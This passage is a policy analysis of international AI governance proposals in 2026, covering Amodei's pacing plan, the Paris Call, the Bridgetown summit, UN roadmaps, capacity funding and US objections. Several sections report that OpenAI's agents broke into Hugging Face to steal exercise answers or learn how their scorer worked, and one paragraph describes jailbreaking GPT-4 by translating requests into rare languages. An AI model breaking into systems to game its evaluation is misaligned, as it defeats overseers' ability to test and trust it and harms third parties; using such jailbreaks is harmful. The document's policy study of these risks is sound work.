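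Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, including desks, badges and laptops, to check both its training and its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These would begin with narrow deals, such as tests before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might lead to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also wants a global standards body but admits that giving it "real teeth" would be hard, according to TechRadar's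 *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

In November, Amodei again proposed a speed limit, as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues offer one way to make such a limit conditional. Governments would specify when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Once it does, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety and into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not sure that even this would do more good than harm, and want governments to prepare for it but not impose it yet.

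Amodei would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while negotiating with it. The Toda Peace Institute objects that dangers on the scale he describes call for a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition, and proposes a UN process on verification. Amodei's essay did not win over the US or China, the two governments most important to its proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times saw an attempt to exclude China from AI governance.

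### What would happen when a model crossed a threshold

Suppose a company is two thirds of the way through training a model. In a test, the model guides volunteers with no scientific background through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. States have agreed to treat this ability as a threshold. The company's home state has joined both the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and an institution of the kind the Call describes.

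The table also uses a framework for regulation that Anthropic published in June 2026. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published by The Decoder, summarises the framework.

| Step | What the texts offer | What no text yet settles |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Governments share reports of serious incidents (the Call); companies report them to a national agency within 15 days (Anthropic's framework) | Whether an alarming test result is an "incident" when nobody has been harmed, and who must tell other states |
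| Test | The home state's institute examines the model (Conditional Treaty) | Whether foreign experts may repeat the test |
| Judge | The institutes decide whether the risk is unacceptable (Conditional Treaty) | What happens if they disagree or the evidence is unclear |
| Convene | An international institution calls states together (the Call) | Who can request a meeting, how soon it must take place and what evidence states may see |
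| Act | The home state enforces a pause (Conditional Treaty) | Whether the company may keep using the unfinished model internally |
| Resume | Development restarts once controls are adequate (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Who decides that they are, and by what test |

A fifteen-day deadline may be too slow. OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face within days, so a report on the fifteenth day would have come after the attack was over. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which could be faster but would leave out every other state. The meeting poses a different problem. A detailed record of the volunteers' success would be a guide to making the virus, so governments would have to act on evidence that most of them could not safely see.

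The pause would be less unfair to the company than it looks, because competitors in member states would also have to stop when their own models reached the same ability. The company would lose its head start, but those competitors would not overtake it. A competitor in a country outside the treaty could continue. A company also has a reason not to test thoroughly, since it loses its lead only if a test finds the dangerous ability.

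### Would anyone notice in time?

The Hugging Face case is evidence against any system that relies on companies to notice trouble. According to Common Dreams, the attack went on for days before anyone at OpenAI knew, and Hugging Face raised the alarm.

Tests can miss things even when evaluators run them on time. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's institute has itself warned that such evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

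It is easier to detect when a compute threshold is crossed, because cloud companies can report how much computing power a customer uses, but states would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improve. Miotti and Wasil propose a threshold that states would review at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a given amount of computation would achieve about 20% more between revisions two months apart (3^(1/6) ≈ 1.2). If they become sixty times as efficient each year, the top of the range that Barnett reports, it would achieve about twice as much.

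Testing during training and placing evaluators inside companies are sensible responses to these problems, and both would have given outsiders a better chance of catching OpenAI's agents. But neither helps with a developer that nobody is watching or an ability that nobody has thought to test. Supporters of thresholds accept that risk in return for the benefits of further development. That trade makes no sense to someone who believes, as Miotti does, that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal.

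### Companies that ask for limits

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would be subject to the rules he proposes and might also profit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to whichever developer is ahead. The chip restrictions he supports would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

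Other parts of his programme are harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That covers Anthropic and exempts small newcomers, the reverse of what a company would want if it were using regulation to keep them out. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop American states from going further, and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points but objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and so encouraging its competitors to race too.

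Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, has less faith in both companies and new agreements. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that the companies would carry on undisturbed through years of negotiations. He thinks the European Union and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the recklessness. Governments could do this while they negotiate, although it would depend on the few with jurisdiction over the leading companies.

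A company's motives matter most where it controls the evidence. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would hire its own independent evaluator. A company that grants access voluntarily can also usually withdraw it. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would reduce this control by having public institutes carry out some of the tests, with a legal right to inspect the model's internals.

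## The case for common standards without a treaty

Supporters of common standards want governments to begin with powers they already have. Each country would keep its own rules on AI, but governments would agree on terms, test models in ways that give comparable results and warn one another about serious incidents. No parliament would have to ratify anything, and work could start without the United States or China. Supporters accept that this approach would provide no way to stop a government from letting a dangerous project go ahead.

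Talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of the delay that supporters of common standards hope to avoid. Governments began those talks in Geneva in 2014. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, they extended them to 2028, according to an AP report cited by the Berliner Zeitung. But armed forces want such weapons, so agreement may be harder there than on AI that nobody could control.

### The Bridgetown proposal

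At the end of the summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks that would bring together safety tests, standards and transparency. Independent assessors would examine advanced models, and governments would report serious incidents across borders. He spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, backed by independent oversight, rather than one model for every country, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

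Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, explained the idea shortly before the summit to Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches. Gill called it "not uniform global regulation", because countries will make different choices. Goldberg understood the aim as practical cooperation rather than an overarching treaty. Gill's list includes a shared understanding of new risks, stronger national testing, and openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. Governments could deal with the remaining risk through insurance or by preparing to withstand the damage.

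Gill also wants the framework to cover more than frontier models, since harm can arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards. This would give more countries a reason to take part, but it could also draw attention away from the few companies whose models might escape control. The AI summits have broadened in a similar way since Bletchley Park.

Independent oversight is the hardest part of the proposal. If each government appoints its own overseer, other countries have to trust that choice. If governments share one, they come close to creating the international agency this approach was meant to avoid. Gill asks for safeguards that outsiders can verify, but his list does not name anyone to verify them. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so the matter will be left to his successor, who will at least inherit a subject that governments care about. By Gill's count, 135 countries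 mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier, although mentioning AI does not mean supporting any particular framework.

The UN's Scientific Panel could supply the shared understanding of risk. In September it released a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel, WAM reported. The Panel needs their help because companies hold much of the evidence about how their models behave. Someone else would still have to turn a common account of that evidence into a test or a limit.

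Another of the Panel's papers stresses the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models did markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A Caribbean government should therefore be wary of relying on a safety test done only in English.

### Making national tests comparable

Public institutes that test AI have worked together since 2024. Eleven governments agreed that their new agencies would share information and research, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that the institutes' network held its second meeting at the Paris summit in February 2025. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI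 Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Shared test results can be misleading when institutes use different scoring methods. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving any given hacking exercise on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per exercise will report a success rate of about 20%. A second institute that allows ten attempts, and counts an exercise as solved if any of them works, will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the attempts are independent. Both institutes have tested correctly, but a government that saw only the two figures might think they came from different models.

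A common standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, whether its safeguards are switched on and how much access the testers have. Experts can settle these details without a treaty. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on one of Meta's models. Pairs of governments can also go further on their own. Canada and Britain, for example, renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*).

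Uniform tests also have drawbacks. If every institute runs the same test, they all miss the same abilities, and developers learn what to train for. It would be safer to standardise how institutes describe and report their tests, and leave each free to add tests of its own.

### The Paris Call, part by part

In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, governments and companies made commitments to each other in three areas. The Élysée published it as a "call", while Government.nl published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a title that is easy to confuse with that of the 2025 Paris summit declaration.

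The signatories commit to building a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, using the institutes' network. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, testers would pay particular attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results to a public repository in a standard format. Countries without an institute could then compare models for the first time using better evidence than the companies' own descriptions. However, the most important results on weapons risks are sensitive and would stay out of the repository.

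The Paris Call sets no common limit on risk. Its signatories say they are building on the promises companies made in Seoul, but those promises let each company choose its own thresholds. If two companies got the same alarming result on the same test, one could release its model and the other could hold back without either breaking the Call. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak.

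The signatories promise better early warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control, and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism for incidents. Governments also plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, which may be one of the more useful promises because it does not rely on a company to report its own failures. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* compares the scheme to an aircraft's black box, with a record of the instructions, tools and intermediate decisions that investigators would need to reconstruct an accident.

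The attack on Hugging Face shows why a shared record would help. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke in to steal the answers to their exercises. METR had concluded two months earlier that the main aim was to find out how the scorer worked. A government that accepts Barrot's account might tell companies to guard their answers better, which would do little to stop agents from trying to learn how they will be scored.

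In the part on responsibilities, developers undertake to publish what is known about their models' abilities, limits and risks, and to strengthen internal oversight. They also undertake to set up ways to interrupt the models and to let qualified outsiders test them, though only "where appropriate". Policymakers undertake to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. That would answer Mottley's question about a hacked bank in Barbados, but they have not yet done it.

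The developer would control the off switch. Diario Huarpe points out that the Call gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown and does not address the difficulty of stopping a system that runs on many servers. In Bridgetown, Mottley asked that governments buying an AI service be able to end its use at any time, as a condition of the purchase. Barbados could then turn off a service it had bought, but not an agent attacking it from somewhere else.

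The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The missing timetable may matter more, because governments often keep unenforceable promises, but nobody can show that a signatory is late if there is no deadline.

### Who signed in Paris

Reports differ on who backed the Call mainly because some count attendees and others count signatories. Eight foreign leaders joined President Macron's meeting, most of them by video, according to the dpa-AFX report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The leaders of Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Bahrain signed, bringing the total to six states with France. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not among the first signatories. Global News listed Japan as an early supporter, but Japan is missing from the Canadian government's list, which Haber's *Yapay zeka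 risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reproduces.

The company figures differ for the same reason, since executives from seven companies attended and ten companies signed. The list stayed open, which probably explains Macron's later figure of 18 leaders.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, and although the United States did not sign, several American companies did. A text without treaty status can therefore include companies whose governments refuse to join, which is an advantage when so few companies build frontier models. However, Google and Meta did not sign, and the value of the signatures from other companies depends on whether they keep voluntary promises.

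### A roadmap through the United Nations

Governments now have many overlapping texts. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide and note that 118 countries take no part in the international ones. Their paper, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation with funding from Norway, proposes a Global AI Governance Roadmap, under which governments would negotiate one framework document with six annexes.

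| Aim | Annex | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | I. Frontier AI evaluation framework | Common tests, risk categories, and thresholds for disclosure |
| Manage risks | II. Declaration on AI and information integrity | Labelling of AI-made content, safeguards for elections |
| Share rewards | III. Infrastructure access framework | Shared computing power and data, with a voluntary fund |
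| Share rewards | IV. Public-sector guidelines | Minimum standards for governments that buy and use AI |
| Align rules | V. Regulatory interoperability mechanism | Minimum documentation, templates for recognising one another's procedures |
| Align rules | VI. Options paper on institutions | A map of existing bodies and three ways to coordinate them |

The fifth annex comes closest to the central idea of this approach. Officials would first work out which requirements in one country match those in another. Governments could then accept each other's paperwork, an arrangement known as mutual recognition. If Canada accepted a British evaluation, the developer would not need to repeat it, and Canadian officials would have more time for other work. But mutual recognition gives developers a reason to go to the most lenient country. The minimum standard would have to be high enough to prevent that,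 and countries with very different laws will find a high minimum the hardest thing to agree on.

Camelli and de Mooij allow 24 months: six for consultation, twelve for working out the content and the last six for negotiating a text for the General Assembly. If the process started when the paper came out in January 2026, the final stage would begin in July 2027 and end in January 2028, about two months after Guterres's deadline.

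The plan would also give the two new UN bodies larger roles than states have agreed to. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Global Dialogue as a forum that does not negotiate, yet they want it to deliver a negotiated document. They expect the Scientific Panel to define test protocols and recommend benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the Assembly's requirement that the Panel's reports be non-prescriptive. They also want an annex to create "enforceable expectations" for platforms, though they call it a declaration. States could widen both mandates when they review the Global Digital Compact, but they would also have to find money, because the Assembly gave the Dialogue no new regular funding.

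Existing forums may resist the Roadmap. Camelli and de Mooij recall friction between the UN's planned tax convention and earlier tax work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and expect similar worries among supporters of the G7's AI process. They present the Roadmap as a complement to such efforts, which may reassure those supporters but would leave the forums duplicating each other's work.

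### How the EU, France, Japan and Britain differ

The Paris signatories agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Governments can read that phrase in very different ways.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company that met a weaker international standard would still have to obey this law in Europe, so the EU has good reason to want common standards at least as strict as its own. However, the Act exempts research,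 testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an incident like the July attack.

France is bound by the Act but has also acted outside the EU. dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of attendees at Macron's meeting and asked whether he was bypassing the Union. France had also called the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September, at which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. Barrot says France did so because serious accidents had happened even though both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He calls the meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate that will take time but cannot be reversed. On this view, the Paris Call is a step towards rules rather than a replacement for them.

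Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants governments to exchange more information about risk assessment and has offered to share the experience of Japan's institute. But she also stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. That position is compatible with common test methods but not with a common duty to act on the results.

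Britain wants international principles before a national law. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered the help of the British AI Security Institute in Paris. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that international agreement should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. If he waits for the Manchester summit, which Gill expects in December 2027, Britain will go another year without a dedicated law, and the compact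 might still not be agreed.

These differences would show as soon as a company discovered that one of its models had escaped from a test. All four governments could accept the same reporting form and definition of an escape, but the EU would want the report to trigger legal duties, and Japan would want to decide for itself what to do next. Negotiators can satisfy both by agreeing on what companies should measure and report, and leaving out what must happen afterwards. The Paris Call mostly does this.

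A G20 compact could reach governments that the Paris Call did not, because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to the group. Norway and Barbados do not belong, although their leaders helped to launch two of the year's main proposals. G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, which gives Washington and Beijing a chance to weaken the text. But in Johannesburg in 2025, the leaders adopted a declaration even though the United States stayed away. Britain could get its compact the same way, but the compact would then not include the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

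## The case for tying safety duties to shared access and help

Most states have no frontier AI developer to regulate, so they would join an agreement as buyers of AI or as places where an accident might happen. Leaders of many developing and small states argue that the countries that build frontier AI therefore have greater duties, and should help others use the technology and protect themselves from it. They add that rules written without their states would lack legitimacy.

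In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill, the UN envoy, argues to Goldberg on grounds of legitimacy that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape decisions about it instead of adapting to what others decide. There is also a practical reason to include them. A developer who faces strict rules at home could look for a host country that has none, and the network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears could include poorly secured machines anywhere. But wide participation does not make rules strong, and only a few governments could stop a dangerous training run.

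### What Mottley asked for in Bridgetown

Mottley's two best-known demands were compensation for a hacked bank and a "kill switch" to cut off a lab's models in an emergency. She made both in answer to questions at the summit, the UN News Service reported.

The first demand is about incentives. A lab that tests its agents carelessly saves time and money, while a foreign bank and its customers bear the loss if an agent escapes. If the lab had to pay, it would have a reason to be careful even when no inspector was watching. Barbados could write compensation into its contracts with AI suppliers, but the lab behind an attack might not have a contract there. The bank would then probably need the help of a foreign court. (Whether the lab's home state would owe anything is a separate legal question.)

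Mottley wants to make the kill switch a condition of sale, but a state needs bargaining power to impose that condition. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could reject its terms at little cost. Macron told the summit by video that governments should make access to their markets conditional on agreement to the Paris Call's principles. Small states would have more bargaining power if they set such conditions together.

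A government also has to be able to manage without the system it switches off. If a hospital or tax office depends on one company's model, switching that model off may do more damage than the fault. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises developing countries to make sure their national systems work with several providers. Doing so would make Mottley's switch much easier to use.

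As well as protection, she wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). She considers safety and inclusion inseparable, because a state that cannot understand and oversee AI systems cannot protect its people.

In August 2025, the prime minister of Barbados warned that the Caribbean risked "being recolonised", this time through people's phones. Dominic Smith, the minister for AI in Trinidad and Tobago, rejected the comparison in Stabroek News' *Trinidad Minister rejects Barbados PM’s concerns about ‘recolonisation’ through AI* (2025). He called AI a tool with no intentions of its own and wanted Caribbean countries to take the lead in using it responsibly. But he agreed that the most developed countries often dominate the information in digital systems.

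### The gap in capacity and the proposed fund

Incident response teams help organisations detect and respond to cyberattacks. High-income countries have 500 of these teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the World Bank's report that Gill cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). If an AI agent broke into a bank, a country without such a team might struggle even to work out what had happened.

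The two totals are hard to compare because most rich countries have a separate team for each critical sector, such as energy or finance (World Bank, 2025). The number of countries with any team is a more useful measure. The bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so six teams could cover at most a quarter of them. World Bank experts similarly estimate that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team (Biometric Update, *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*). In 2024, 15 of the 48 countries in the bank's two African regions had a working team. Barbados, however, is classed as high-income, so comparisons by income can hide the weaknesses of small states.

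Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow the gap. In New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Nine months later, the Berliner Zeitung reported that the UN was seeking about that amount in initial pledges and that the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

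Three billion dollars would not pay for much frontier AI development. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100 chips, it would buy 96,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. One company may need that many chips to train a single frontier model. Divided equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, the same money comes to about $22 million each, which could pay for a small testing institute and a response team in each country for several years.

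It is less clear whether the money would go to safety. Guterres has spoken of skills, data and affordable computing power, and a government could spend its whole share on these without testing any models. Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a larger plan to coordinate $1 billion a year for a decade, according to iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*. Its backers promote it as a source of jobs and productivity. Private investors have more reason to fund those than a safety institute, because the institute would earn no money.

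The UN has made more progress with a network for sharing expertise, which now has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

### The New Delhi Declaration

The declaration from the February summit in New Delhi is mainly about access. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsements, from 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The South Centre counted all 92 as countries. Barbados is not on the list. The text covers seven themes, with at least one voluntary initiative mentioned under each.

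| Theme | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Trustworthy AI | Trusted AI Commons: shared tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Energy efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |
| Science | A network of scientific institutions that use AI |
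| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI elsewhere |

Governments mostly "take note" of these initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without necessarily approving them. A country could therefore endorse the declaration and ignore every initiative in it.

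This helps explain how the United States could sign. Free Malaysia Today reported that Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI" a day before the text came out. The declaration did not require the United States to accept any such governance. Its signatories promised to respect national sovereignty and, on security, recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". China, which offers AI aid to developing countries, could support wider access without accepting limits on its own developers. Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine also endorsed the text, which is another sign that it required little of its signatories.

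Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took American support as a sign that the industry had approved the agenda and that the agenda would not meaningfully protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, found the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to build on them with binding ones.

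Kak's criticism is hard to rebut on safety, since the signatories set no tests or limits. Developing countries also got little they could insist on. The builders did not promise them a specific amount of money or computing power, or accept any safety duty in return for their cooperation.

### Dividing duties as climate law does

Climate law has a principle for that kind of exchange, called common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share a duty to deal with a common problem, but the extent of each state's duty depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and how much it can do. Governments adopted the principle at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and wrote it into the UN climate convention.

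In the 1992 UN climate convention, developed countries agreed to take the lead in cutting emissions, and the richest of them agreed to help pay developing countries' costs. The parties also recognised that how far developing countries met their commitments would depend on whether rich countries delivered the promised money and technology. A similar clause in an AI agreement would tie developing countries' safety duties to the help they receive.

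The Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories include the United States and China, comes close to the first half of this idea. The text published by the UK government says that those who develop frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. But these developers are mostly companies, and the declaration does not say that the states where they are based owe anything to other states.

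Applied to states, the principle might divide the work like this:

| Group | Examples | What they might owe | What they might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | United States, China | Independent tests, warnings to other states, most of the funding | Assurance that developers cannot escape the rules by moving |
| Chip suppliers | Taiwan, the Netherlands | Records of sales, no sales to unmonitored projects | Common rules, so that competitors cannot take the lost sales |
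| Users | Barbados, Kenya | Oversight of AI in public services, reports of incidents | Test results, an off switch, help with local testing |
| States with few chips and little AI | Many low-income countries | Action against attacks launched from their territory | Money, training and more time to comply |

Some places belong in more than one row. Taiwan is a special case because it is not a UN member, so negotiators would have to find another way to include it.

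Negotiators would also have to choose between dividing duties by income and dividing them by role. The climate convention treated China as a developing country, and the Kyoto Protocol gave it no target for cutting emissions. Under an AI agreement based on the same lists, Luxembourg would have heavier duties than China. Sorting countries by what they build would avoid this. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to an expert report that GDN Online cited in July 2026. If states paid into the $3 billion fund in those proportions, the United States would owe $2.25 billion, China $450 million and all other countries combined $300 million.

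Neither country has agreed to anything of the kind, and computing power is only a rough measure of how much danger a country creates. A careful lab may use more of it than a reckless one, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. The shares would also need regular updating. The climate convention's lists of countries hardly changed while China became the largest emitter, and American senators had objected from the start that the Kyoto Protocol would not bind China.

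### A frontier model for the middle powers

Middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI, could also build a model together. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, proposed this in November 2025 with researchers from Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They warn that countries without their own frontier models, or the hardware to train them, will face a choice between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). They recommend that mid-sized economies pool computing infrastructure, data and talent.

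A country that co-owned a model would not have to fear a foreign company or government cutting off its access. A kill switch does not offer this protection, since it only lets a buyer stop using a system. But the project would be expensive. The World Bank reports that the largest American AI companies are due to spend more than the annual output of many countries. The partners would also share mostly with one another, and Barbados could contribute little of what they need.

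A joint laboratory could make AI safer or less safe. It might be easier to inspect than a private one, because each partner could demand access. But it would also be another competitor at the frontier, and its partners might be reluctant to stop while American and Chinese companies continued.

The World Bank doubts that developing countries need anything so large. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that can work by text message or on a basic phone, for tasks such as medical screening and weather forecasts for farmers. These tools would meet many of the needs that leaders raised in New Delhi without adding another frontier developer, but they would not enable Mottley's country to build frontier AI on its own terms.

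### Does sharing AI also spread the danger?

The more people who have a powerful model, the more who can misuse it. The risk depends on what governments share. If people in Kenya use a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. If the company hands over the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model and train its safeguards away. The New Delhi signatories spoke favourably of both open-source AI and wider access to AI resources, but did not say how capable a model would have to be before sharing should stop.

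Shared chips are less of a problem than shared weights. A regional pool of chips could be used to train or run a dangerous model, but a few large facilities are easier to monitor than many small ones. MIRI's draft would require governments to declare such a pool anyway.

Supporters of sharing can also reply that a country does not need to own a dangerous model to learn how to test one. A team in Barbados could check over the internet whether a model refuses harmful requests in the local creole, a test that developers abroad might never think to run. Such tests protect people elsewhere too. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got round GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages that are rare in training data, something anyone with a translation program could have done from any country.

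The reply works less well for the most dangerous abilities. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a virus has to know what a correct answer looks like, and testing a model's hacking ability teaches the tester a good deal about hacking. Governments would have to limit this training to people they trust, and many small states would probably be left out. Those states could still learn to run the language tests and to investigate attacks on their own networks, but they would depend on others for the results of weapons tests.

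## The case against global rules: the United States position

The United States government wants other countries to use American AI and offers to help them do so, but it rejects global rules on how companies build the technology. Its refusal matters more than any other country's because most of the leading developers are American.

### The argument for national control

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest account of the reasoning in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". American voters can remove politicians who make a bad rule, but they cannot remove the officials of an international body. Kratsios also warned that centralising control in the name of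 safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. Someone seeking power would have reason to take over a single authority that controlled all frontier AI, and no independent developer would be left to compete with them.

A global body could also give rivals a say over American technology. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, Chinese inspectors would have to approve large training runs in American data centres. Vance warned in Paris against coordinating with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI, as Stancy (2025) reported in *'Deregulatory flavor'*.

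The United States also objects to the cost to business. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. He said that the European Union's data protection law leaves small firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some block European users as a result. Kratsios added that a focus on speculative risks keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

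National control also offers an alternative to a shared halt. A halt works only if every state keeps to it, and a state that cheats gains most when its rivals have stopped. A country with a year's lead could stop for six months to fix a safety problem and still be ahead, without having to trust any other state. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more, according to AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. Trump also said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". A lead may protect Americans from a hostile state with better AI even if they never slow down, but it protects them from losing control of their own systems only if they use the time to fix safety problems.

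These arguments are much stronger against some proposals than others. China would gain real power over American companies under MIRI's draft, but hardly any from an agreement on how to report test results. Rules can exempt small developers, as Anthropic's June framework does. Kratsios also compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world abandoned for decades. But national regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear power stations, so his example is a warning about strict rules in general rather than international ones.

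### From Paris to Shenzhen

The United States gave no clear reason when it declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on 11 February 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. Katz (2025) reported in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* that the declaration called for "promoting the coordination of international governance". An official from a country that signed said the Americans disliked the multilateral language, according to Euro2day's *ΗΠΑ και Βρετανία δεν υπέγραψαν τη διακήρυξη για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. Still, Vance told the summit that the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

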